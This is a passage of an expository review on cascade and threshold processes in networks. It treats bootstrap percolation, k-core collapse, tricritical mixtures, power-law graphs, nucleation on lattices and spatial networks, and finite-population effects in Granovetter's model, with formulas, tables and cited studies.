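| Change in the order parameter at distance δ before the jump | δ^(1/2) | δ^(1/2) |
| Fluctuations at distance δ | δ^(−1/2) | δ^(−1) |
| Number of avalanches of size s | s^(−5/2) | s^(−7/3) |
| Largest avalanche short of collapse | n^(2/3) | n^(3/4) |
| Shift of the average threshold in a finite system | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/2) |

The square-root law is the same in both classes, so observing it does not tell us which class a system belongs to.

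To test the role of symmetry, Bonamassa and colleagues simulated a magnet whose temperature rises as its magnetisation falls. Changing the feedback rule turned the symmetry on or off, and the exponents switched between the two predicted sets. They also simulated interdependent networks, a contagion process, electrical fuses and a model of the superconducting films. These systems all lack the symmetry, and their results matched the first class.

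How ordinary k-cores fit in is less clear. They lack the symmetry, so their largest avalanche short of collapse should grow as n^(2/3), as Goltsev and colleagues also estimated, but Lee, Jo and Kahng measured growth as √n. Bonamassa and colleagues argue that random differences between networks of the same size can hide the critical exponents, and they designed their measurements to avoid this. Their pruning test gave an exponent of 2/3, but it used the 2-core of a network with three-way links instead of the 3-core of a random graph.

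Cho and Kahng (2026), in *Recent Progress on Hybrid Percolation Transitions*, list the older exponents for the 3-core and leave how it relates to the two classes for later work. Bonamassa and colleagues do not rule out further classes. The plateau and the square-root laws therefore have much firmer support than any formula for how the largest survivable avalanche grows with network size.

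## Networks in which the jump shrinks or disappears

The active fraction jumps where the branching factor b reaches 1. In some networks b stays below 1 at every seed fraction, so the active fraction rises smoothly as we add seeds. In others, even a tiny seed fraction is already above the one where the jump would occur. Neither kind of network has a jump at a positive seed fraction, but only the first is hard to activate.

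### Too little or too much reinforcement

With an activation threshold of 1, each seed activates its entire connected component, so Baxter and colleagues find only the continuous transition of ordinary percolation. A single seed in the giant component can still activate almost all of a dense network. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree 5, it activates 99.3% of the nodes.

For higher thresholds, we can set b = 1 and eliminate the seed fraction from the equations of the earlier sections. With x = cZ, this gives

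$$c = x + \frac{P(\text{Poisson}(x)\le r-1)}{P(\text{Poisson}(x)=r-1)}.$$

The right side is smallest at x = r − 1. If the mean degree is below that minimum, b never reaches 1.

| Activation threshold r | Mean degree above which a jump exists | Seed fraction at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 4.50 | 17.9% |
| 4 | 5.89 | 24.2% |
| 5 | 7.22 | 29.1% |

At mean degree 5, thresholds of 2 and 3 produce a jump, but a threshold of 4 does not, because too few nodes have enough neighbours to sustain a cascade. Baxter and colleagues find that the highest threshold with a jump is proportional to the mean degree.

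### Damage shrinks the jump

Random damage that leaves a fraction p of the nodes lowers the mean degree from c to pc. For c = 5 and r = 3, the jump therefore exists only when 5p exceeds 4.5, or p exceeds 0.90. Baxter and colleagues call the point where the jump first appears a special critical point and put it at p = 0.893 for this network. Solving their equations gives 0.90, which is the better figure because it also agrees with the threshold mean degree of 4.5 that Janson and colleagues proved.

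In this table, all shares except p are shares of the surviving nodes.

| Surviving fraction p | Seeds at the jump | Active just before | Active just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 13.7% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 15.4% | 31% | 70% |
| 0.92 | 16.8% | 36% | 61% |
| 0.90 | 17.9% | 44% | 44% |

The square-root law changes at the special point. When there is a jump, the curve of the seed fraction needed for each value of Z rises to a peak, dips and rises again. The curve is parabolic near the peak, which produces the square root. As p falls, the peak and the dip move together, and at p = 0.90 they merge into a single level point, near which the curve is cubic. The active fraction then approaches its value at the special point as the cube root of the remaining distance.

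A cube root is even steeper than a square root close to the critical point. At p = 0.90, increasing the seeds from 17.8% to 18.0% of the survivors raises the active share from 37% to 52%, although there is no jump. In a real network, this rise would be hard to distinguish from a jump. The curve is much gentler at p = 0.70, where each extra seed adds at most about two active nodes on average.

### Mixed thresholds

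So far every node except the seeds has had the same threshold. In the heterogeneous k-core, pruning thresholds differ between nodes, as in the mixture that Baxter and colleagues compared with bootstrap percolation. Take an Erdős–Rényi graph with thresholds of 1 and 3 and let random damage increase. The equations give three outcomes:

- If fewer than 6.3% of the nodes have threshold 1, the giant core disappears in one jump.
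- Between 6.3% and 9.4%, the giant core jumps to a smaller size and then shrinks continuously to zero.
- Above 9.4%, it shrinks without any jump.

Cellai, Lawlor and colleagues (2012) give the exact upper limit, 1 − e/3, in *Critical phenomena in heterogeneous k-core percolation*. This equals the seed fraction for r = 2 in the first table because the two problems share an equation. A node reached along a link in the core already has one of the three neighbours it needs, so it needs two more.

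In the simpler case of networks that mix thresholds of 2 and 3, Cellai, Lawlor and colleagues (2011), in *Tricritical point in heterogeneous k-core percolation*, found that the jump shrinks steadily as the share s of threshold-2 nodes grows, and vanishes when s reaches exactly one half. Physicists call this a tricritical point because a line of continuous transitions meets a line of discontinuous ones there. *Correlated percolation and tricriticality* (2012) obtains the same value by following the pruning over time.

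To see where the one half comes from, suppose the core is small, so that x, the average number of neighbours that can support a node, is small too. A threshold-2 node at the end of a link needs one more supporter, which has probability of about x − x²/2. A threshold-3 node needs two, with probability of about x²/2. The mixture therefore survives with probability

$$s\,x+\left(\tfrac12-s\right)x^2.$$

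If s is below one half, the second term is positive, and support grows more than proportionally with the size of the core. A large core can then sustain itself at a density where a small one cannot, which makes a jump possible. If s is above one half, support grows less than proportionally, and the core can start from zero.

| Share with threshold 2 | Mean degree at which the core appears | Core when it first appears |
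|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.35 | 27% |
| 25% | 2.80 | 15% |
| 40% | 2.36 | 4.9% |
| 45% | 2.19 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 0 |

At the tricritical point, the core grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold. With more threshold-2 nodes, it grows as the square of that distance, like an ordinary 2-core.

The match at one half is specific to thresholds 2 and 3. A threshold-4 node needs three more supporters, and the chance of that, about x³/6, is too small to cancel the −x²/2 from the threshold-2 nodes. Cellai and colleagues find that in a mixture of thresholds 2 and 4, the jump persists until 29.6% of the nodes have threshold 2. When that share is between 22.4% and 29.6%, the core jumps to a smaller size and then shrinks continuously to zero. If every threshold is 3 or more, the core can never vanish continuously. A mixture of thresholds 3 and 8 can collapse in two separate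 jumps.

We can use the threshold mapping to translate the tricritical point from pruning to activation. In a random network where every node has four neighbours, pruning thresholds of 3 and 2 correspond to activation thresholds of 2 and 3. If all nodes need two active neighbours, seeding 12% of them activates the whole network. If half of the nodes need three instead, the final active fraction is 17% with 12% seeds, 37% with 20% and 78% with 30%. It reaches 100% without a jump when a third of the nodes are seeds.

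Mixing thresholds can shrink or remove the jump because it spreads the flips out. When all nodes have the same threshold, few flip at first, and marginal nodes accumulate until they can flip together. In a mixed population, low-threshold nodes flip early, a few with each added seed, so they have already flipped when the cascade grows. High-threshold nodes still need several more neighbours to flip at that stage. Fewer nodes are therefore marginal at the same time, and b can stay below 1.

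Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*, tested this for fractional thresholds on Erdős–Rényi graphs with mean degree 10. They drew each node's threshold from a normal distribution with mean 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, and varied its standard deviation. They added seeds one at a time and recorded the largest rise any single seed caused. At a standard deviation of 0.24, this rise was the same share of the network at every network size, as a true jump requires. At 0.26, the share shrank as the network grew. The thresholds must therefore be very diverse to remove the jump, since even a uniform distribution over the whole range has a standard deviation of only 0.288.

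In *Dynamics of social contagions with heterogeneous adoption thresholds*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2015) also found that mixing low- and high-threshold adopters can turn a discontinuous transition into a continuous one.

The model can be solved exactly when thresholds are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A node with m of its k neighbours active has then flipped with probability m/k, so each active neighbour adds the same amount, 1/k, and the branching factor stays constant throughout the cascade. At mean degree 10 the branching factor is about 0.9 when seeds are rare, so the final active fraction rises smoothly with the seed fraction, but cascades are large. Seeding 1% of nodes activates 10% of the network, seeding 5% activates 38%, and seeding 10% activates 57%. If all thresholds are 0.5, a small seed set changes little. Diverse thresholds remove the tipping point partly by letting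 small seed sets spread further, but they can also hold back a large seed set because some nodes have very high thresholds.

### Heavy-tailed degrees

In many real networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. The usual model is a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d falls as d^(−γ). If γ is between 2 and 3, the mean degree is finite, but the second moment, the average of d², grows without limit as the network grows.

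Suppose only a tiny fraction Z of links lead to active nodes. A node with many more than 1/Z links still has more than r active neighbours, for any fixed r. Because links lead to hubs so often, the chance of reaching such a node along a random link is proportional to Z^(γ−2), and Baxter and colleagues obtain

$$Z \approx f + aZ^{\gamma-2},$$

where a is a constant. For γ = 2.5, the last term is proportional to √Z. If Z is one in a million, √Z is one in a thousand, so low activity always generates more activity. The equation has no small solution, and in the limit of infinite size any positive seed fraction activates a finite share of the network.

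Amini and Fountoulakis (2011), in *Bootstrap percolation in power-law random graphs*, proved this for a random graph in which pairs of nodes link with probability proportional to the product of their assigned weights. A node's weight is roughly its expected degree. If the largest weight is on the order of n^(1/(γ−1)), the critical number of seeds is on the order of

$$n^{(\gamma-2)/(\gamma-1)}.$$

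For γ = 2.5 this is n^(1/3), or about 100 seeds in a million nodes and 1,000 in a billion, ignoring constant factors. The largest hubs in the million-node network have around 10,000 links, so with 100 random seeds each hub has about one seed among its neighbours. With many times more seeds, the number next to each hub exceeds any fixed threshold r, which is why r does not appear in the formula. The hubs are also densely linked to one another, so activation spreads among them and then to nodes with fewer links.

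The jump has moved to a seed fraction of zero, but the change is still abrupt in terms of the number of seeds. Far below the critical number, the seeds almost certainly activate no other node, and far above it they activate a fixed share of the network. Amini, Fountoulakis and Panagiotou (2014) showed in *Bootstrap Percolation in Inhomogeneous Random Graphs* that this share does not depend on the number of seeds, as long as they remain a vanishing fraction of all nodes. For γ = 2.5, a smallest weight of 1 and r = 2, their formula gives 38%. The mean degree is then 3, and an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same mean degree has no jump and barely responds to so few seeds. Activation is easier still when the seeds are chosen among the hubs, and Amini and Fountoulakis prove that the number of seeds then only has to grow with the network, however slowly.

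Heavy-tailed degree distributions remove the jump because their hubs make the network easy to activate. In pruning, the same hubs help preserve the core, and Baxter and colleagues find that a giant heterogeneous core survives any amount of random damage short of total removal.

The boundary lies close to γ = 3. Fountoulakis, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *A phase transition regarding the evolution of bootstrap processes*, prove that a vanishing share of seeds can activate a finite share of the network essentially only if the tail of the degree distribution is at least as heavy as a power law with exponent 3. For exponents between 3 and 4, the usual jump remains possible, but the giant active component starts to grow more slowly. *Bootstrap percolation and the geometry of complex networks* (2014) reports that a vanishing share of seeds can also activate a finite share of networks where nodes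 have positions and tend to link to nearby ones, if the exponent is between 2 and 3.

Every real network has a largest degree, which can bring the jump back. When degrees have a fixed limit, their second moment is finite, and activity can again die out if it is so low that even the largest hubs have few active neighbours. If no weight in the example above exceeds 100, the equation of Amini and colleagues gives a jump at a seed fraction of about 0.15%, where the active share rises from 0.2% to 35%. With a limit of 1,000, the jump comes at about 0.005%, or 48 seeds in a million nodes. Limiting degrees therefore raises the number of seeds needed, but the limit has to be low to make much difference.

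The results above assume that hubs need the same number of active neighbours as other nodes. If each node needs a quarter of its neighbours to be active, a hub with 1,000 links needs 250 active neighbours. In *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026) studied when a very small seed can start a large cascade under such fractional rules. For the parameters they compared, these cascades were generally possible over a smaller range of conditions in power-law networks than in Erdős–Rényi graphs.

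If thresholds near zero are common enough, adding links to a network eventually makes large cascades possible from very small seeds. If such thresholds are rare enough, adding links eventually prevents these cascades, because one active neighbour becomes too small a share of a node's contacts. The average threshold does not determine which case applies. The analysis covers only very small seeds, so a network that resists them may still jump when the seed fraction is larger.

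## Cascades on lattices and spatial networks

Links in a random graph can join nodes at any distance. In power grids and road networks most links are short, so nearby nodes share many contacts and their states are not independent. Activation can then build up in one patch and spread outward while the rest of the network is still far from tipping. Physicists call this nucleation, by analogy with ice spreading from a small crystal in cold water.

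### How a patch grows on the square lattice

On a square lattice, every site has four neighbours. Suppose the activation threshold is 2 and a solid rectangle of sites is active. Each site just outside an edge has one active neighbour inside the rectangle. A single seed in that line activates the rest of the line and enlarges the rectangle, because the sites next to the seed have two active neighbours, and once they activate, so do the sites next to them.

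A seed two lines away from the rectangle also lets it grow. The site between them has active neighbours on opposite sides, so it activates. Activation then spreads along the first line and, from the seed, along the second. The rectangle stops growing only when the two nearest lines on each of its four sides contain no seeds.

Long edges make this unlikely. If 1% of sites are seeds, the chances for a square are roughly these:

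| Side of the active square | Chance that a given adjacent line contains a seed | Chance that growth stops at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 45% |
| 50 | 39% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.00001% |

A small patch almost always stops growing early, but one with a side of a few hundred sites is practically certain to take over the lattice. The smallest patch that keeps growing by itself is called the critical nucleus, and its side is on the order of 1/p, where p is the seed density.

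### Why a large enough lattice always flips

Critical nuclei are rare, but an infinite lattice must contain some, so every site eventually activates at any positive seed density p. Duminil-Copin and Hartarsky (2024), in *Sharp metastability transition for two-dimensional bootstrap percolation with symmetric isotropic threshold rules*, date the first proof to 1987. Aizenman and Lebowitz then worked out how large a finite lattice has to be, in *Metastability effects in bootstrap percolation* (1988). They proved that the outcome on an L × L lattice depends on p log L, where log is the natural logarithm. The whole lattice almost certainly activates if p log L is above one constant, and almost certainly does not if it is below a smaller constant.

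Holroyd (2002), in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation*, closed the gap between the two constants. As p shrinks and L grows, the probability that the whole lattice activates tends to 1 if p log L stays above

$$\frac{\pi^2}{18}\approx 0.548,$$

and to 0 if it stays below.

A rough calculation explains the form of the result. Start with one seed at the corner of a future square. To grow from side k to side k + 1, the square needs a seed in the next column and one in the next row, each k sites long. Both are present with probability of about (1 − e^(−pk))². Multiplying these probabilities over all k and replacing the sum in the exponent by an integral gives

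$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{p}\int_0^\infty -\ln(1-e^{-z})\,dz\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{\pi^2}{3p}\right).$$

This is too pessimistic because growth can skip a single empty line. It fails only if two adjacent lines are both empty. If each line contains a seed with probability u, avoiding such double gaps multiplies the probability by about

$$\beta(u)=\frac{u+\sqrt{u(4-3u)}}{2}$$

per line instead of u. For u = 0.5, that is 0.81 instead of 0.5. With β in place of u, the integral drops from π²/6 to π²/18, and a nucleus forms at a given place with probability of about exp(−π²/(9p)). A lattice has L² places where one could start. The expected number of nuclei is therefore about 1 when L² = exp(π²/(9p)), which is the same as p log L = π²/18.

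This argument shows only that the lattice flips above the constant. To show that the lattice does not flip below the constant, Holroyd had to rule out every other route to full activation, such as several smaller rectangles forming separately and merging. He split each fully activated rectangle into smaller ones that activated from separate seeds, split those in the same way, and showed that all the resulting histories together are not much more likely than steady growth from one nucleus.

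Holroyd also gives the constant for a stricter rule, under which a site needs one active neighbour in its row and one in its column. Growth then cannot skip a row or column, and the constant is π²/6, three times as large.

The seed density needed to flip the lattice is therefore about 0.548/log L. It falls to zero as the lattice grows, but very slowly. Halving it requires squaring the side length L, for example from 1,000 sites to a million. The formula is accurate only for enormous lattices, which is why simulations with sides of up to 28,800 sites had suggested a constant of 0.245. A random graph with the same four neighbours per node and the same threshold needs 11% of its nodes as seeds, however large it is.

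The threshold mapping implies that the 3-core of a large square lattice collapses after any positive fraction of random damage. The same is true of the k-core on a d-dimensional lattice with 2d neighbours per site whenever k > d.

The same constant determines the activation time on an infinite lattice, where a typical site activates after about e^(0.548/p) rounds, roughly its distance from the nearest nucleus. Duminil-Copin and Hartarsky extend this result to a wide class of rules with larger neighbourhoods. If the edge of a large active region needs α extra seeds close together to advance, the activation time is about exp(λ/p^α), where λ depends on the rule. For α = 2, halving the seed density raises the activation time to its fourth power.

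Nucleation fails on the square lattice when the threshold is 3. The corresponding pruning threshold is 2, so any closed loop of inactive sites stays inactive. The smallest loop is a block of four sites, and even when 20% of sites are seeds, 41% of such blocks contain no seeds. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Controlled Geometric Reorganization in 2D Bootstrap Percolation*, simulated lattices with sides of up to 180. With a threshold of 2, the lattice responded most strongly within a narrow range of low seed densities, and this range was lower for larger lattices. With a threshold of 3, activation soon stopped because no more sites qualified, and with a threshold of 4 it stopped after about one step.

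### Link length decides the kind of transition

Networks with adjustable link lengths span the range between the square lattice and the random graph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct routes to phase transitions in spatial activation systems*, placed a million nodes on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid with opposite edges joined, and linked them at random until the mean degree was 10. They drew each link's length l with probability proportional to e^(−l/ζ), so ζ sets the typical length. Each node needed six active neighbours to activate.

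As in a random graph, the active nodes formed a giant component before the seed fraction was high enough to activate most of the network. Link length had little effect on when this component formed, but it determined how mass activation happened.

| Typical link length ζ | Transition | How activation spreads | Duration at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | Continuous | Many small clusters grow and gradually merge | – |
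| 6 and 12 | First-order | One patch reaches the critical size and its edge sweeps across the network | Proportional to L/ζ |
| 1,000 | Hybrid | Nodes flip everywhere, slowly at first and then all at once | Proportional to L^(2/3) |

The transition changes from continuous to abrupt at a link length ζ of about 6. With shorter links, each step activated fewer nodes than the one before, and activation stayed near where it began. With ζ = 12, one cluster passed the critical size after about 50 steps and then expanded on its own. The active fraction jumped but did not follow the square-root law.

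With ζ = 1,000, links can reach anywhere and the network is effectively a random graph. The square-root law held again, and after a long plateau most of the network activated between steps 68 and 74. The transition came at 24.21% seeds in the simulations, matching the random-graph equation, which gives a jump in the active fraction from 35% to 92% at that point.

The durations are good evidence that the two abrupt transitions have different causes. A front that moves at a steady speed takes twice as long to cross a network twice as wide. Longer links let it move further in each step, so doubling ζ halves the time. Neither rule holds in the random-graph case, where the duration grows as L^(2/3), the cube root of the number of nodes, as in the single-node cascades described earlier.

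The seed fraction needed to activate the network was lowest at the critical link length. Shorter links prevent a patch of active nodes from forming a front that can advance. Longer links spread the patch's influence over so many distant nodes that few of them get the six active neighbours they need. Zhang and colleagues found separate transitions for connection and mass activation only at intermediate activation thresholds, and a single transition at low or high thresholds.

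### When a local patch succeeds and random seeds fail

A network that random seeds fail to activate may still be vulnerable to a concentrated group. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let networks of 250,000 nodes settle after random seeding, then activated every node inside a circle and continued the process. They found three regimes:

- In the activatable regime, random seeds were enough and no extra patch was needed.
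- In the metastable regime, random seeds left most of the network inactive, but a patch above a critical radius spread to all of it.
- In the inactivatable regime, even a patch nearly as wide as the network failed to spread.

Counting links suggests why the third regime exists. About half the links of a node at the edge of a large patch lead into the patch. On the square lattice, half is two, which meets the threshold, so one seed can start a new line. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, half is five and a node needs six, so the sixth active neighbour must come from outside the patch. If 22% of the nodes outside are active, roughly what the random-graph equation gives for 20% seeds, the node's five outward links supply 1.1 active neighbours on average. If far fewer are active, the average total stays below six however large the patch is.

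The patch also needs a minimum radius because the region that influences a node has a width set by ζ. Zhang and colleagues approximate a node's chance of activating from the share of this region that the patch covers. With the same background of 22% and ten links per node, the chance is 66% if the patch covers half of the region and 19% if it covers a quarter. A patch much smaller than ζ cannot cover half of the region. Their theory also requires that the remaining inactive nodes not form gaps wide enough to cut off the advancing edge.

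In the metastable regime, the critical radius did not grow with network size. A patch with a radius of 20 contains about 1,260 nodes, whether the network has a quarter of a million nodes or a billion. By comparison, raising the random seed fraction from 20% to 24% takes 10,000 more seeds in the smaller network and 40 million more in the larger one. The critical radius also changed abruptly at the border of the inactivatable regime. There, a small increase in the link length or the seed fraction could allow a modest patch to activate a network that no patch could activate before.

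Zhang and colleagues conclude that arbitrarily large systems can remain stable under random seeding in this regime. This is unlikely to be strictly true, for the same reason that a large enough square lattice always flips. If a patch of seeds of fixed size is enough to flip the network, random seeding will produce one somewhere in a sufficiently large network, so the measured boundary between the activatable and metastable regimes should move as networks get larger. The network size required may be too large to matter in practice, since at a seed fraction of 20% a given group of 300 nodes consists entirely of seeds with probability of about 10^(−210). Looser clusters that can also flip the network are much more likely, but nobody has calculated how much more likely for this network.

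### Growing holes in spatial k-cores

Pruning has the same three kinds of transition, except that a hole grows instead of an active patch. The simplest example is the 4-core of a square lattice. Removing one site leaves its four neighbours with only three neighbours each, so they drop out too, and the hole spreads until nothing is left.

*Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems* studied the 5-core on the type of network that Zhang and colleagues used, again with a million nodes and a mean degree of 10. For a node with ten neighbours, a pruning threshold of 5 corresponds to an activation threshold of 6, so the two studies examined nearly equivalent processes.

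The critical link length was again 6. At that length, removing 27.6% of the nodes at random destroyed the core, compared with 32% in a random graph. When links were slightly longer, the collapse began where the network happened to be sparsest. At ζ = 10, one hole grew visibly between steps 140 and 280, while the surviving nodes elsewhere remained well connected. The giant component therefore stayed large until the hole had spread across much of the network.

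This model also has a metastable regime, in which a hole spreads and destroys the whole network only if its radius exceeds a critical value. This critical radius grew with the network only while the links were long compared with the network's width, and then levelled off. Beyond that point, adding nodes at the same density did not make the network safer against a local attack.

These simulations do not show how the first hole forms. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined this in a different model in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*. Each site of a square lattice depends on one partner at most r steps away, and it fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the giant component. The transition became abrupt at r = 8.

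For r well above 8 but much smaller than the lattice, the collapse had two stages. A slow cascade first thinned out a region about r sites wide, in a number of steps that grew as r^(2/3) and did not depend on lattice size. The resulting hole then expanded at a speed proportional to r, so it crossed a lattice of width L in a time proportional to L/r. On a lattice 5,000 sites wide with r = 50, the slow stage lasted about 15 steps.

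When r is as large as the lattice, the weakened region covers the whole lattice, and only the slow stage precedes the final collapse. The duration of this stage then scales as L^(2/3), as Zhang and colleagues measured for long links. Nucleation seems to begin with the same kind of slow cascade as the hybrid transition, but confined to a small area. However, this model is not a k-core model, and Xue and colleagues did not test whether the r^(2/3) law holds for k-core pruning.

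They also measured an average branching factor by removing a random node from the surviving network and counting the failures in the next step. With links as long as the system, the branching factor was 1 at the threshold, as in a random graph. With shorter links it stayed below 1, even past the threshold, because the average covered the whole network, most of which was still robust, and not just the one region about to fail.

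### Does the hybrid transition survive in finite dimensions?

The hybrid transition is well established on random graphs, but physicists have disagreed about whether it also occurs in three-dimensional systems such as magnets, glasses and granular materials. Harris and Schwarz (2005), in *1/d Expansion for k-Core Percolation*, started from a lattice with infinitely many dimensions d, where the tree equations are exact, and calculated corrections in powers of 1/d. Up to the third power, the jump and the critical behaviour still occurred at the same density. They concluded that the hybrid transition also occurs in high dimensions.

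*Fate of the Hybrid Transition of Bootstrap Percolation in Physical Dimension* (Rizzo, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion for dimensions below 8. Rizzo takes M copies of an ordinary lattice and randomly rewires each link across the copies. With infinitely many copies, short loops disappear and the tree equations hold. With a large but finite number, loops have a small effect, which Rizzo can calculate step by step.

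Rizzo found that these corrections act like a random field, a disturbance h whose strength differs from place to place. Let m be the difference between the local density of the core and its value at the jump, and let σ be the distance from the threshold. Leaving out the influence of neighbouring places, and with suitable units, the resulting equation is

$$m^2=\sigma+2h.$$

Without disorder, h is zero and m follows the square-root law. But wherever h is below −σ/2, the equation has no real solution. The full equation has the same problem, and Rizzo concludes that the hybrid transition disappears as soon as the lattice departs from the tree-like limit. Physically, this can be pictured as nucleation. A large lattice always contains some places much weaker than average, which fail before the whole system becomes critical.

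The two calculations need not conflict, because Harris and Schwarz worked down from infinite dimension and Rizzo's result applies below dimension 8. Rizzo's argument covers only transitions that develop out of the one on random graphs, so it cannot exclude an unrelated hybrid transition on some particular lattice. Researchers have built such transitions by changing the pruning rule, but their correlation length grows faster than any power law near the threshold, unlike on random graphs.

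Simulations of ordinary lattices have not found a hybrid transition either. Shi and colleagues cite Branco and Silva (1999, *Universality class for bootstrap percolation with m=3 on the cubic lattice*) for evidence that the 3-core in three dimensions has a continuous transition with the exponents of ordinary percolation. *K-core attack, equilibrium K-core, and kinetically constrained spin system* (2024) adds that only the core's giant component undergoes this transition. A cube of eight sites is a 3-core by itself, so some 3-core survives at any density. In four dimensions, Parisi and Rizzo (2008, *On k-Core Percolation in Four Dimensions*) found a strictly first-order transition for the 4-core.

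Lattice simulations can mislead when k is greater than the number of dimensions. *K-core attack* reports an abrupt transition for the 4-core of the cubic lattice, yet on an infinite cubic lattice any random damage destroys this core. The apparent threshold exists because the lattice is finite. Holroyd notes that the threshold shrinks as 1/log log L, where L is the lattice width, which is even slower than on the square lattice. To halve the threshold found on a lattice 1,000 sites wide, the width would have to grow to roughly 10^20 sites.

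Shi and colleagues studied k-core transitions in two dimensions. They took a triangular lattice up to 4,096 sites wide, allowed links between any two sites within a distance r, and kept each link with the same probability. For every finite r, the transition was either continuous or first-order, though some borderline cases could have been either. The 6-core, for example, had a continuous transition at r = 4 and a first-order one at r = 6. In the first-order cases, the core size jumped but did not follow a square-root law above the jump.

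The position of the jump also depended on lattice size. For the 6-core with r = 6, larger lattices needed a higher mean degree to keep their core. The required value approached about 9.55, and its distance from that limit shrank in proportion to 1/log L. A random graph needs only 8.37. This slow drift is expected from nucleation, because a larger lattice is more likely to contain a hole big enough to grow. It also supports the expectation that the boundary of the metastable regime moves with network size.

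Shi and colleagues present their result as a challenge to *Nucleation phenomena*, which reported a hybrid transition for long links, but the two sets of simulations are compatible. *Nucleation phenomena* found the hybrid behaviour when links were about as long as the network was wide. Shi and colleagues saw similar behaviour for the 3-core with r = 64, where each site has 14,844 possible neighbours, but on larger lattices with the same r it faded and the transition became first-order. The two papers disagree about whether a hybrid transition remains as the network grows with link length fixed, and the results on larger lattices indicate that it does not.

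The hybrid transition can still leave traces where it does not strictly exist. Rizzo and Voigtmann (2019), in *Solvable Models of Supercooled Liquids in Three Dimensions*, studied a related model of liquids that become sluggish as they cool. Such models have a sharp transition on tree-like networks that becomes a gradual slowdown in three dimensions. In a spatial network of a given size, the random-graph equations can describe a collapse well if the links are about as long as the network is wide. If the links are much shorter, the outcome can depend on a single weak patch.

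## How sharply the threshold can be located in a finite population

Theorems about jumps describe what happens as a network grows without limit. Real populations often have hundreds or thousands of members, and near the threshold, two populations with the same settings can end in opposite states. The range of seed fractions where this happens narrows as populations grow. The centre of the range can also differ from the theoretical threshold, and on lattices this difference is much larger than the width of the range.

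### A population where everyone responds to the total

In a threshold model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1978, each person joins once the active share of the whole population reaches their own threshold. There is no network, so the only randomness is in the thresholds. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, draw them from a symmetric Beta distribution, in which half of all thresholds lie between about 0.33 and 0.67 and very few are near 0 or 1. A fraction 3A² − 2A³ of people then have a threshold of at most A. With a seed fraction f, the final active fraction in an infinite population is the smallest solution of

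$$A = f + (1-f)(3A^2-2A^3).$$

Z satisfies the same equation in the random network where every node has four neighbours and needs two active ones to become active, so the critical seed fraction is again 1/9. At that seed fraction, a stable and an unstable solution merge, and the active fraction jumps from 1/4 to 1.

Ishikawa and Fontanari calculate the exact probability of every outcome in a finite population. A cascade stops at k active people if the seeds activate some group of that size and everyone else has a threshold above k/N, where N is the population size. Because the probabilities of all stopping points add up to 1, they can be calculated one after another.

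In a group of nine people, one seed is exactly the critical fraction. Each of the other eight has a threshold above 1/9 with probability 96.6%, so nobody joins with probability 0.966⁸, or about 76%. The cascade stops partway in 19% of cases and reaches all nine in only 6%. It takes three seeds, a third of the group, to raise the chance of full activation to 50%.

### How wide the uncertain range is

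In a population of 10,000 with 1,111 seeds, the bottleneck is at 2,500 active people. To get past it, the cascade needs about 1,389 of the 8,889 non-seeds to have thresholds of 1/4 or less. That is also the expected number, but the actual number typically differs from it by about 34. If more people than that qualify, the cascade usually goes on to activate everyone, and if fewer do, it stops.

Extra seeds can make up for a shortfall. Each one is worth 0.84 of a missing recruit, because 16% of people would have had a low enough threshold anyway. A typical deviation of 34 recruits is therefore equivalent to about 41 seeds. Deviations of this kind grow as √N, so as a share of the population they shrink as N^(−1/2). In the limit of large N, Ishikawa and Fontanari obtain the probability of full activation as

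$$\Phi\!\left(2.465\,\left(f-\tfrac19\right)\sqrt{N}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The table gives the range over which this probability rises from 10% to 90%.

| Population | Critical number of seeds | Uncertain range, in seeds | Uncertain range, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 28 | 20 to 37 | 7.9% to 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 1,059 to 1,163 | 10.6% to 11.6% |
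| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 110,591 to 111,631 | 11.06% to 11.16% |

The uncertainty is about who is in the population. Once the thresholds are fixed, rerunning the cascade with the same people and the same seeds always gives the same result.

Cascades that fail near the threshold stop slightly below the bottleneck active fraction of 1/4. When the seed fraction is exactly critical, the average gap is about 0.388 × N^(−1/4) in a large population of N people. Failed cascades therefore end with an average of about 21% active among 10,000 people and 24.6% among 80 million.

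Averaging over runs hides how outcomes split at the critical seed fraction. Half of very large populations end with an active fraction near 1/4 and half end at 1, so the mean is 5/8, although almost no population ends near 5/8. The variance between runs does not shrink to zero as the population grows.

A smooth transition can be harder to locate than a jump. Ishikawa and Fontanari also studied thresholds for which the active fraction rises continuously to 1, and there the uncertain range narrows only as N^(−1/3). For 10,000 people, N^(−1/3) is 4.6%, while N^(−1/2) is 1%. In one such case, theory predicts full activation once a third of the people are seeds, but for a population of 10,000 with that many seeds, their fitted formula gives an average of about 7% still inactive.

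### Why small populations are harder to tip

The formula with Φ gives a probability of 50% at the critical seed fraction, but the exact figure for nine people is 6%. The formula accounts for a shortfall of recruits at only one level of activity, the bottleneck at 1/4, but a shortfall at the levels just below or above it also stops a real cascade. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that this lowers the probability by an amount that shrinks only as N^(−1/6), so halving the error requires a population 64 times larger. In their simulations, the measured curve still differed visibly from the formula at 10 million people.

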